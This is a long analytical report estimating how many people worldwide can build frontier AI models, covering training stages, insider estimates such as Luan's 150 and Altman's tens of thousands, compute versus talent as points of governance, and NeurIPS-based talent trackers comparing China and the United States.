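# How many people can build frontier AI, and how concentrated they are

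## What "able to build frontier AI" means, and why the number matters

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in March 2023, but newer systems have since overtaken it. Building one takes an organised effort to write software, collect trillions of words of text and run thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes three technical inputs: data, algorithms, and compute, which is the processing power of the chips. People supply the expertise to combine these inputs. Estimates of how many people have that expertise differ widely, in large part because estimators define "able to build" differently.

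### The work of a training effort

A current AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Before training, a team has to choose the architecture, which sets how many parameters and layers the network has and how the layers pass information to one another. Teams usually start from an existing design. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), by Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, notes that Meta built Llama 3 on the design of Llama 2, and that the Chinese model Kimi K2 started from the architecture of DeepSeek-V3. It recommends changing a proven design only when a test shows that the change helps. The usual test is an ablation, a small training run that differs from a reference run in one ingredient.

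Data preparation comes next, and it is a large and often unintuitive job. The start-up Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a text collection of 23.8 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Reflection's staff drew on web pages, computer code, scientific material and PDF files, then removed duplicates and any test questions that would inflate the model's scores. Reading a text is not enough to judge whether it will make good training data. The Hugging Face engineers give the example of a huge archive of scientific papers, which should be superb training material but can make small models worse because the papers are specialised and narrow in style.

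The next step is pretraining, the main run, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next token and an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions. The network is too big for one chip, so engineers split it and its data across thousands of chips, which must exchange results at every step. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a talk from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, explains that such a job runs in lockstep and fails when any one machine fails. If each machine fails about once a year, a job on 16,000 machines will have about 44 failures a day. The training run for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, on 16,000 chips, had 419 failures in 54 days, roughly one every three hours, and automatic systems recovered from 99% of them.

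Building those automatic systems is itself a job. The software has to save the state of the model often enough that a crash wastes little work, and one save of Argonne's 20-billion-parameter model takes up 232 gigabytes. When Argonne first tried saving in the background, the saves competed with training traffic on the same network and crashed the whole job. Some failures leave no error message. In May 2026 an Argonne run trained for 37 steps and then stopped producing output. After thirty minutes a watchdog program stopped the job, replaced one machine as a guess and started again. Engineers at Arcee, who trained on 2,048 chips of a new type, set an alarm to go off after three minutes without a completed step. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), they also had to try successive nightly releases of a software package until they found one that worked.

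Experience at a small scale does not carry over reliably. Foreman's group trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 7.77 trillion tokens with little trouble. When the group tried 80 billion parameters on 512 machines, training broke down within 14 steps with each of three optimizers. Foreman attributes the failures to the 16-bit number format, which could not handle a network that wide. A gentler start and a cap on the size of each adjustment fixed the problem. One of the three failed runs used about 6,100 machine-hours.

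A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Post-training makes it follow instructions, solve problems, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. Much of this is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Reflection ran this stage for four weeks on 10,500 chips and generated more than 100 million attempts, which the company believes is among the largest such runs by any lab that releases its models openly. The next stage is evaluation. Reflection's staff tested how well Beam could code, reason, help with biological and chemical weapons, and carry out offensive hacking. They also looked for signs that people could lose control of it, and brought in the outside firms Gray Swan and Irregular to attack it.

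Another job, deciding which experiments get compute, continues throughout this sequence. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and put only 9.6% of it into the final runs behind its released models. They estimate shares of 22.6% and 12.3% for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and unreleased models. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but in all three cases most of the money went on finding out what works. The person who picks the experiments therefore has more influence over the result than you might expect from the term "training run".

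Many people have chosen an architecture or cleaned a dataset at small scale, and public guides cover both. Far fewer have kept a training run going on ten thousand chips or more, done reinforcement learning at that size, or divided up a research budget of billions of dollars, mostly because they lack access. Hugging Face calls training a learning-by-doing discipline, in which a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model a year, and nobody can practise on ten thousand chips without an employer who has them. Three well-known open projects on Foreman's list, OPT-175B, BLOOM and GLM-130B, used between 384 and about 1,000 chips. The groups inside OpenAI were small too. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits 36 people with pretraining data, 24 with what it calls "training run babysitting" and eight with hardware correctness, and several names appear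 on more than one list. Those credits cover one model at one company, and other companies have trained comparable models since, so the world total is certainly larger now.

### Leaders, contributors and reproducers

The jobs above require different amounts of skill, so a count means little unless it is clear whom it includes. It is useful to distinguish three groups, each roughly contained in the next.

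A leader is a person who could plan and direct a frontier training effort from start to finish. Jakub Pachocki is as clear an example as the public record offers. OpenAI named him overall lead for GPT-4's pretraining and later listed him among the seven people under "Leadership" in its credits for o1, a model it trained to reason at length before answering. By September 2025 he was the company's chief scientist, and in the interview *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, Pachocki, Chen and colleagues (2025) discussed how OpenAI sets priorities for its compute. But OpenAI named a different overall lead, John Schulman, for GPT-4's reinforcement learning, so the credits do not prove that either man could have directed the whole effort alone.

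A contributor is a person who has done, or could do now, skilled research or engineering on a frontier effort. Contributors include the eight people who checked GPT-4's hardware for errors, the data engineers, and the specialists in splitting a model across chips. "Could do now" also includes an engineer who has kept a slightly smaller training run going elsewhere and whom a frontier company could put to work next month.

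A reproducer is someone who could use published methods to train a model at a level the frontier passed a year or more ago. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026), Vooturi, Kalamkar and two colleagues, all Intel researchers in India, wrote their own training software and pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 3,072 chip units, using a ready-made dataset of 4 trillion tokens. They also started training models of up to 220 billion parameters, but stopped each after 100 billion tokens, which was enough to show that the software scaled but far too few to produce a finished model.

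Two figures from Hugging Face show how much easier this has become. Dozens of contributors spent a year on the software, text and vocabulary for BLOOM, an open answer to OpenAI's GPT-3, before and during pretraining. To pretrain a model like Llama 3 today, the company's engineers think "you probably only need two or three people." This informed guess assumes that those people already have the chips, and it leaves out post-training, for which the same engineers would add more people. Still, published designs and free software have clearly let small teams do work that once needed large ones, so the line between contributors and reproducers keeps moving.

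The groups don't nest perfectly. A specialist in chip networking may be valuable on a frontier run but unable to train even an old model without help. A more basic problem for counting is that nobody observes ability directly. A country can count its surgeons because they need licences, but nobody needs a licence to train a large model. The only real test is to give someone the chips and see whether they succeed, and hardly anyone gets that chance.

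Every estimate therefore counts a proxy: a paper at a leading conference, a name in a model's credits, a job at a certain company, or a reputation among insiders. Each proxy includes some people who can't build frontier AI and misses some who can. Counts of recent papers miss researchers whose employers forbid publication. OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 include product managers and a group that forecast how the release might speed up AI development, who may not be able to train a model. Estimates based on reputation include only people the estimator knows of.

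### People and chips as points of control

Governments and safety researchers want the number to learn what they could control. Current controls on AI development rest mainly on chips. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board on how one country could check another's claims about its AI work, gives five reasons for watching compute. Frontier training needs it, in amounts that have doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Large clusters are physical, so they are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Owners can stop others from using their chips. Anyone with access can measure chips by their speed, memory and connections. Few companies control the supply, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

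Sastry and colleagues had earlier rated all the inputs of AI development, including people, as high, medium or low on four of these tests. They rated compute high on all four. They rated talent, their word for skilled people, medium on detectability, excludability and concentration of supply, and low on quantifiability. They judged data and algorithms harder to detect than people, and rated neither high on any test.

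The ratings are the judgement of a group of policy researchers rather than measurements. People are rated partly detectable. They are less visible than a large data centre, which covers several football fields and may draw tens of megawatts, but researchers publish, change jobs and put their employers' names on their profiles. People rate low on quantifiability because their abilities are hard to measure, even though a payroll is easy to count. Sastry and colleagues point out that citation counts, the usual measure for scientists, favour older researchers and vary from field to field. People rate fairly high on concentration because relatively few companies own enough chips for people to learn the rarest jobs.

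Knowledge is less excludable than computing hardware. A government can stop a shipment of chips at the border, and the owner of a cluster can cut off a user. But people keep what they know, and when one person explains a method to a colleague, both of them have it. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. They also argue that privacy and freedom of association and thought rightly restrict what a state may do about talent, outside a few accepted tools such as visas and research funding.

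By this comparison, chips are a much better point of control than people, but one reason to count people anyway is that chip controls have gaps. The UN board warns that a developer can rent data centres in another jurisdiction, and that sophisticated checks inside the chips would take years to develop and install. Sastry and colleagues list progress in algorithms among the limits of compute governance, since a better algorithm needs fewer chips to reach the same capability. They also note that researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about as much data and compute as had been available before, so the advance came from people. If building frontier AI ever needed few chips, the people who understood the method would be the remaining scarce input, which is why some writers have proposed monitoring researchers.

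Unlike chips, people can also act on their own judgment. The UN board lists legal protection for whistleblowers as one of its four means of verification, so that employees can confirm or deny what their employer claims. Sastry and colleagues note that protests by Google's staff led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US defence contract. Such refusals and disclosures have more influence when the company would struggle to replace the employees involved, which depends on how many other people could do their jobs.

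Is the group that can build frontier AI small enough, and settled enough in a few places, for anyone to monitor it? Could it grow through better published methods, AI systems that do the engineering, or a new kind of algorithm that opens the work to people from other fields?

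## What people inside the industry say the number is

Most published estimates of how many people can build frontier AI are guesses by people who do the work or hire for it. The lowest are in the dozens and the highest is in the hundreds of thousands. Much of that gap comes from differences in what interviewers asked and what each speaker chose to answer.

### People who could run the whole effort

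The most precise figure comes from David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.) Luan led research and engineering at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, while it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and later led Google's work on large language models. He has since left Amazon (Bonifield, *Amazon AGI Lab Head David Luan Departs to Focus on AI Development*). In August 2025, Heath asked him on The Verge's podcast Decoder how many people could conceive and train a frontier model "holistically" (*Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*).

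Luan said the answer depended on how generous one wanted to be. He put the number of people he would trust with "a giant dollar amount of compute" at "probably sub-150". That is close to the definition of a leader, but trust depends on a track record, so his test would exclude able people who have never had that much compute. He didn't say whether he was including people at Chinese companies.

The other figure for this group, which is older and vaguer, comes from *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI. The author recalls an "accomplished AI technologist" once saying that "maybe 100 people" in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model. The commentary doesn't name the technologist or give the year of the conversation, and the author adds that the number has grown since. The figure agrees only loosely with Luan's, because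 the two speakers may have been describing the field a couple of years apart.

### People who could build a model together

Luan added that "another 500 people or so" would be extremely valuable contributors, as long as enough of the 150 were there to lead them. The two groups add up to about 650. Luan agreed with Heath that the total was probably less than 1,000.

Naveen Rao had accepted the same upper limit eight months earlier. He was then vice-president of AI at Databricks, a company that sells data and AI software, and was closely involved in recruiting its top researchers. In *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), The Verge asked him whether he thought fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model, and he answered "Yeah". In both cases the interviewer supplied the round number. Luan had done some arithmetic first, whereas Rao's answer would fit 900 people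 as well as 200. Another of Rao's remarks suggests the lower end. A Blaze Media opinion piece, *Just hundreds of people control earth's future. What do they want?*, quotes him as saying that "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise to train the best models.

Rao was also talking about researchers in particular. He told The Verge that the pool of people who can build and manage the computing infrastructure was growing, and that the shortage was of top researchers, where hiring was "like looking for LeBron James". Luan's definition of a contributor would include some of those infrastructure engineers, so the two men's totals, though similar, probably don't cover quite the same people.

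In May 2025 Reuters reported a wider range, in a story carried by the Gulf Times. Eight sources told its reporters that the elite group numbered anywhere from "a few dozen to around a thousand". These were star researchers whose individual work can determine whether a model succeeds, and they need not be able to lead. Rao gave The Verge the example of a chip programmer from his old company whose code, he said, handles every answer that OpenAI's models produce. By Rao's own passing estimate, the programmer may have saved the company $4 billion. Reuters didn't report how many of its sources gave low or high figures, or whether they had the same sort of person in mind.

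The number in circulation had hardly changed by May 2026, when two news sites relayed a Euronews analysis of the competition for AI staff. In Mediafax's Romanian article *Salarii de un milion de dolari pe an și bonusuri uriașe*, unnamed experts estimate that probably only a few hundred researchers and technical leaders can build the most advanced systems. tportal's Croatian article *Ova industrija stvorila je tržište rada kakvo Silicijska dolina nije vidjela* gives the figure as "perhaps" a few hundred and cites no experts. Neither article explains how the figure was reached, and it may just repeat the guesses of 2025.

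### Everyone with the relevant skills

Estimates are larger when they count everyone who could do useful work, not only the best people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed a treaty to stop work towards superintelligence, AI that is much smarter than people at everything. They all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that such an AI would probably wipe out humanity. Their treaty would ban some research as well as large training runs, so they considered how many researchers it would have to cover. They concluded that the people with the skills to contribute are "likely only thousands or tens of thousands".

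They explain their reasoning in their notes on Article IX of the draft treaty. They added up the people credited with six well-known models (GPT-5, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2) and got 2,708. Anthropic and xAI publish too little to include, and other companies may also have capable staff, so they raised the total to about 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies. Nearly half of that figure is an allowance for people not counted in the six models' credits.

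Scher and colleagues say the group critical to frontier work is much smaller, "likely numbering in the hundreds", but the only evidence they cite for this is Luan's interview. They also estimate the size of larger groups. They put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, the staff of the main chip companies at around a million, and the number of people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions. That last estimate draws on, among other things, the 4.8 million students who have taken one popular online machine learning course. No calculation in the notes produces the figure "tens of thousands", which covers the range between the 5,000 employees and the 70,000 conference attendees.

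*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) also gives "thousands or tens of thousands" and calls tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. However, it relies on Scher and colleagues for this and includes no count of its own.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given an even larger figure. On 8 August 2025, a CNBC presenter asked him how small the group was that companies were paying so much to hire. Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*, reports that Altman first described what the companies making huge offers hoped, which was that only a few algorithmic ideas separate today's AI from superintelligence and that a "medium-sized handful of people" can find them. He later gave his own view that there were probably "tens of thousands or hundreds of thousands of people in the world" capable of this kind of work, and many thousands whom OpenAI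 could find.

Altman and Luan could both be right, because "capable of" is a much looser test than Luan's. It includes talented physicists who have never trained a large model but could learn to, whereas Luan was counting people who already know how.

### The figures side by side

The table sorts the estimates by the group of people each speaker seems to have had in mind.

| Group | Who gave the figure, and when | Figure | What the speaker was counting |
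|---|---|---|---|
| Finders of the missing ideas | Sam Altman, describing employers' hopes, August 2025 | "medium-sized handful" | People who might discover the last steps to superintelligence |
| Leaders | David Luan, August 2025 | "sub-150" | People he would trust with a giant compute budget |
| Leaders | Unnamed technologist quoted by Brookings, early 2025 or before | "maybe 100" | People who know how to make a state-of-the-art model |
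| Leaders and the most valued contributors | David Luan, August 2025 | About 650, "probably less than 1,000" | The 150, plus 500 who would add a great deal |
| Leaders and the most valued contributors | Naveen Rao, December 2024 | Under 1,000 | Researchers who can build a new frontier model |
| Leaders and the most valued contributors | Naveen Rao, date unknown | "a couple hundred" | People with the expertise to train the best models |
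| Leaders and the most valued contributors | Eight sources of Reuters, May 2025 | A few dozen to about 1,000 | Star researchers who can make or break a model |
| Leaders and the most valued contributors | Unnamed experts cited by Euronews, May 2026 | A few hundred | Researchers and technical leaders able to build the most advanced systems |
| Contributors on company staffs | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | About 5,000 | Technical staff of top AI companies |
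| All with relevant skills | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Thousands or tens of thousands | People able to contribute to frontier research |
| All with relevant skills | *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, June 2026 | Tens of thousands | The same, on the same evidence |
| Potential contributors | Sam Altman, August 2025 | Tens or hundreds of thousands | People capable of the work, trained for it or not |

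Most of the disagreement is about whom to count. Altman's figure for potential contributors is at least a hundred times Luan's figure for leaders, and possibly a thousand times or more. Figures for the same group are much closer. The two for leaders are 100 and 150. Those for leaders together with the most valued contributors range from about 200 to about 1,000, excluding the bottom of Reuters' range, where the sources probably had leaders or idea-finders in mind.

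Estimates of the larger groups are less precise. A single speaker's answer of "thousands or tens of thousands" or "tens of thousands or hundreds of thousands" could be off by a factor of ten or more. An insider could list 150 names and argue with a colleague about who belongs on the list, but nobody could do that for 50,000 people.

The agreement about the smaller groups is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the speakers did not all reach their figures independently. Scher and colleagues took their "hundreds" from Luan, and The Verge suggested the figure of 1,000 to both Luan and Rao. Euronews does not name its experts, so they may have read the earlier interviews. That leaves Luan, Rao, a technologist whose estimate was reported secondhand, and any of Reuters' sources who had made their own estimates.

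### What the speakers stood to gain

Several of these people were hiring, or had to defend what hiring cost. The sources for the Reuters story were a dozen people who had helped recruit AI researchers. It reports pay packages of $20 million a year at Google DeepMind and of more than $10 million for OpenAI's top researchers, while leading engineers elsewhere in big technology companies averaged about $540,000 in salary and shares. Employers who spend that much need a reason, and scarcity is the obvious one. Luan told Heath that the prices were "totally rational" because there were so few such people. He also recommended "tiny teams with lots of compute" to people choosing an employer, and added that his own lab at Amazon was one.

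Rao had a similar stake. Databricks was completing a $10 billion funding round the week he was interviewed. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told Fortune (2024) that the money would go toward competing for AI talent. Rao said that most of it would let employees sell their shares, which also helps to keep them.

Employers back their claims with money, however, which is good evidence that they find certain people very hard to replace. It is much weaker evidence of how many others could do the same work, since a company can bid only for people it has heard of. Reuters describes a firm, Zeki Data, that looks for promising researchers nobody has noticed yet, using statistical methods borrowed from professional sport.

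Altman had the opposite incentive in August 2025, two months after he said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. An employer in that position would like everyone, including the staff, to believe that replacements are plentiful. That August, he told CNBC that some companies were chasing "a few shiny names". In late 2023, he had posted admiringly about engineers and researchers who are worth 10,000 ordinary ones. The two statements are compatible, because a few people can be extraordinary while many others are good enough, but he stressed rarity before the bidding began and abundance during it.

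MIRI's team has an interest in a low estimate, because it wants a research ban to look practical and says that the scarcity of skilled people would make compliance easier to verify. Its estimate is still higher than the recruiters' figures, probably because an inspector who ignores a competent researcher may miss a violation, while a recruiter can ignore everyone who isn't worth outbidding a rival for. If that interest shows anywhere, it is in treating the millions of people with basic AI knowledge as a "higher-end" case and basing the argument for feasibility on the few thousand at the top.

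The Brookings commentary also has a thesis to support, that AI researchers hold unusual power over their employers and ought to use it. That thesis is more convincing if there are only about a hundred such researchers.

### How quickly a small number goes out of date

Altman recalled in 2026 that about 50 people had once been both skilled enough to work on AGI and convinced that it was possible. Of the two requirements, conviction seems to have excluded more people. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), he said that OpenAI's original pitch to recruits was to come and build AGI, and that the idea was then so "heretical" that it put off 99% of the world. A count that depends on belief can grow very fast, because skilled researchers can change their minds quickly. By May 2025 Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, had gathered about 60 people at a start-up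 with no product, according to Reuters. That was more than the entire group Altman remembered, though not all of them would have met both of his requirements.

Skill takes longer to acquire, and people in the industry disagree about how much longer. The Brookings author thinks supply will stay tight because the work often calls for doctoral-level training, which takes years. But Luan told Heath that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years before. He thinks a newcomer can reach an unsolved problem by asking just four or five questions, and can then become the world's expert on it. Sébastien Bubeck, who left Microsoft for OpenAI in 2024, told Reuters that his team included exceptional mathematicians who would never have entered the field without its recent progress. If Luan is right, a figure like 650 is a count for one year, and another few hundred people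 could join the field within a few years.

Luan doubted that the number at the top would grow as freely, because the work is hard to divide. In ordinary software, one engineer can write the save feature while another handles cloud storage, and neither gets in the other's way. A training effort produces a single model, so a choice made in pretraining can disrupt the reinforcement learning or the work on speed, often in ways nobody predicted. Adding people soon makes things worse, and Luan expected the number with a seat at the best-funded efforts to stay "somewhat capped". That limits how many people can lead at any one time, though those who leave keep what they learned. Newcomers also depend on people with that experience, so Luan advised surrounding junior staff with a few colleagues who had been through earlier training attempts.

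## Counting from conference papers

Talent trackers are easier to check than an insider's guess because they start from published lists of authors. Their compilers take the papers accepted at a leading AI conference and find out where the authors studied and where they work now. The best known is *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that closed in 2025. It uses papers from NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the most selective meetings in the field. In 2026, The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* and the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, repeated the exercise for the 2025 conference.

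### How a tracker turns papers into people

The 2022 conference accepted 2,671 of 10,411 papers, and tracing every author by hand would have taken too long. MacroPolo instead drew 186 of the accepted papers at random and traced all 867 of their authors, according to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. Its 2019 sample had 175 papers and 675 authors.

The compilers searched LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources for each author's first degree, highest degree and current employer. They also noted who was still a graduate student and who worked in a company. They recorded both the country where each person works and the country where the employer has its headquarters, so a researcher in the American office of the Chinese company Tencent counts as working in the United States for a Chinese institution. If an author listed several affiliations, the compilers used the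 one in the email address on the paper.

MacroPolo gives these estimates a margin of error of 7 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a share near one half, the usual formula for the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of independent observations. This gives 3.3 points for the 867 authors and 7.2 points for the 186 papers, or 6.9 after a standard correction for drawing from a pool of only 2,671 papers. The stated margin is therefore based on counting each paper as one observation, which is sensible because co-authors often work in the same place. With a margin this size, two editions have to differ by about ten points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

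The country of an author's first degree stands in for their country of origin. In an earlier study of the 2018 conference, MacroPolo (2019) used the location of the author's high school where it could find one, and called both measures imperfect. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Washington Post article by Damien Ma, describes two well-known examples. Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan and studied at Princeton, so a tracker would record her as American. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua University and is recorded as Chinese, although he is now a professor at MIT. He also has a post at Google DeepMind, so whether he counts as a company researcher or an academic would depend on the email address on his next paper.

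MacroPolo calls its sample the "top-tier (top ~20%)" of AI talent, based on the conference's acceptance rate, which was 21.6% in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022. Its narrower group, the "most elite" 2%, comes from papers that the organisers chose for a talk on stage. In 2022 there were 190 of these out of 10,411 submissions, and the compilers traced all 955 authors, so the "most elite" figures for that year have no sampling error. In 2019, however, the organisers gave talks to only 0.5% of submissions, so the "most elite" groups of the two years are not directly comparable, as the 2022 group represents a share of submissions more than three times as large.

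The two 2026 studies used the same principle with larger samples. The Economist's journalists randomly selected 600 papers from the 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors, according to the Spanish version of their article, La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 people, about 40% of all 25,677 authors. Their data came from OpenReview, the website where researchers submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own career histories, according to Stan (2026) in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. AI coding tools processed the data and people checked the results. A sample this large has almost no random error, but it includes only people with full career histories. They may differ from the other 60%, since a student has far less to fill in than someone who has held several jobs.

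### Where the authors studied and where they work

The table gives the main results. The 2019 figures and the 2022 shares by workplace come from MacroPolo's data, as quoted in Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* The 2022 American share of first degrees comes from The New York Times' *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.: Talent*.

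| Conference | Who counted | Authors traced | First degree in China | First degree in the US | Work in China | Work in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | MacroPolo | 675 | 29% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | MacroPolo | 867 | 47% | about 18% | 28% | 42% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | The Economist | almost 4,000 | 51% | 12% | 37% | 32% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 10,280 | 57% | 13% | 41% | 34% |

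In six years China went from employing about one author in nine to employing more than any other country. Two teams with different samples found this change, and it is far larger than the margin of error. The number of authors with first degrees from China had started rising long before. According to MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem*, about 100 NeurIPS authors in 2009 had studied as undergraduates in China, compared with nearly 1,000 in 2018.

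The shares in the two studies of 2025 differ by up to six percentage points, but the ratios are almost the same. In both, there were a little over four authors with Chinese first degrees for each one with an American first degree, and about 1.2 authors working in China for each one in the United States. This would happen if The Economist kept people with missing histories in its total and Ma and Yang left them out.

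Smaller differences are harder to interpret. Ma and Yang put the 2022 shares by workplace at 46% for the United States and 27% for China, instead of 42% and 28%, possibly because some figures go by the location of the job and others by the employer's headquarters. The studies also disagree on whether American dependence on Chinese graduates is rising or falling. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38% of top researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The Economist found roughly 35% in 2025, whereas the Carnegie Endowment reports a rise of four points over the same period. Either way, Chinese graduates make up more than a third of the American group.

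More of those who study in China now stay there. Sheehan and Zhuang put the share at 37% for 2019, and Ma and Yang found 57% in 2022 and 69% in 2025. The United States kept 89% of its graduates in 2025, South Korea 77% and Europe 60%. Combined with the table, these rates imply that about 96% of the authors working in China also took their first degree there, compared with only about a third in the United States.

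Ma and Yang also report a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures match, to within rounding, the number of sampled authors who work in each country minus the number who took their first degree there. They therefore reflect moves made over whole careers, many of them long before 2025, rather than one year's migration.

Readers who look for the tracker online may find quite different figures. A page called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labelled version 3.0, reports a sample of 4,622 researchers and says that 16% of China-educated researchers worked in China in 2019 and 11% do now. The page is on the site that used to host MacroPolo's archive. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives* still carries a closing notice that "no new work will be published henceforth on this site", and *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, by the current operators,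 describes the site as an independent research platform.

The newer figures are inconsistent. According to the page's method section, they cover every author of the 9,087 papers accepted at three conferences, which would mean about half an author per paper. The 16% for 2019 is also implausible. If 29% of all authors had studied in China and 16% of those had stayed, they would have made up under 5% of all authors, and more than half of the 11% working at Chinese institutions would have had to come from universities abroad. With Sheehan and Zhuang's 37%, those who studied in China and stayed would make up almost exactly 11% of all authors. Sheehan also worked on the original tracker, so 37% is the better figure.

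### What became of 100 researchers

A tracker records names, so anyone can look up the same people years later. Sheehan and Zhuang did this with the 2019 sample, which included 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were then at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. The 87 stayed through visa delays, the pandemic and, for some, a feeling that the authorities suspected them. With a sample of 100, the true share who stayed probably lies between 79% and 92%.

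Few of the people in the 2019 group left, so most of the fall in the American share must come from new authors who began and remained in China. People returning after settling abroad are a smaller factor, though returns are growing among those with foreign graduate degrees. The Economist found that 12% of Chinese authors with such degrees had gone back by 2019 and 28% by 2025.

The ten who left had more influence than their number suggests. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. In a tracker, Yang counts the same as a first-year doctoral student listed fifth on a paper.

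Six years after publishing at NeurIPS, 41 of the 87 researchers worked for American companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in temporary research posts. More than half of the company group worked for Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or Tesla, and only some people at those companies train large models. So fewer than half of the 87 even worked for the kind of employer that could have put them on a frontier training run.

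### Most authors have never trained a frontier model

The "top 20%" label describes papers, not the people who write them. If each paper independently had a 25% chance of acceptance, a person who submitted four would have a 68% chance of getting at least one accepted. Everyone named on an accepted paper counts, whatever they contributed. Large research groups that submit many papers with many co-authors will have most of their members in the "top 20%".

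The group also grows with the field. The acceptance rate has stayed between a fifth and a quarter while submissions have more than tripled, from 6,614 in 2019 to 21,575 in 2025. Accepted papers rose from 1,428 in 2019 to 2,671 in 2022 and, by Nikkei Asia's count, 5,290 in 2025. The average author list also lengthened, from 3.9 names in the 2019 sample to 4.7 in 2022 and about 6.6 in The Economist's sample. Multiplying papers by names gives about 5,500 authorships in 2019, 12,400 in 2022 and 35,000 in 2025, including duplicates. Treating these totals as a count of the elite would imply that it grew more than sixfold in six years.

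Removing duplicates reduces the 2025 figure to 25,677 distinct authors, according to Ma and Yang. They count 5,823 papers, about 500 more than Nikkei Asia, perhaps because they include additional tracks, such as the one introduced in 2025 for papers that argue a position on AI's effects on society (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025, *From Beijing to San Francisco*). At 6.6 names a paper, each author would appear on about one and a half papers on average.

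Ma and Yang call these authors the "Navy Seals" of the field. Their number is about forty times David Luan's 650 leaders and most valued contributors, and five times the 5,000 technical staff whom Scher and colleagues estimated for all the top AI companies. Even if all 5,000 had published at NeurIPS that year, they would have been less than 20% of the authors. A few of the rest will have left such companies and could go back, but most have never had the chips to build frontier AI.

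Peking University, Tsinghua and KAIST, a South Korean technical university, rank first, second and third in the Carnegie Endowment's list for 2025. Google, first in 2022, is no longer in the top three. All three leaders are universities, where researchers can study how to compress a model or adapt it to a new task without ever running ten thousand chips. Many authors are also very young. The data firm Digital Science, whose figures La Nación reprints, classes 47% of China's active AI researchers as students, against about 30% in the West.

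The rankings also depend on the counting rule. MacroPolo gave each paper one point and divided it among the authors, so if two authors worked at different universities, each university got half a point. Praas and colleagues checked every accepted paper and counted each institution that appeared on it, including second affiliations. Nikkei Asia reports that their data put Tsinghua first, Google second and Peking University third. Google does better when a researcher who also holds a university post can count for both employers.

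Sources other than NeurIPS change the picture more. Digital Science counts about 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. Zhang (2025), in *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase*, reports a similar Chinese total of 52,000 for 2024, up from under 10,000 in 2015. The Chinese Academy of Sciences accounts for 3,453 of them and Tencent for 992. But interface's *talent in talent out*, a European study that follows more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals through online career profiles, finds that the United States and India have the most.

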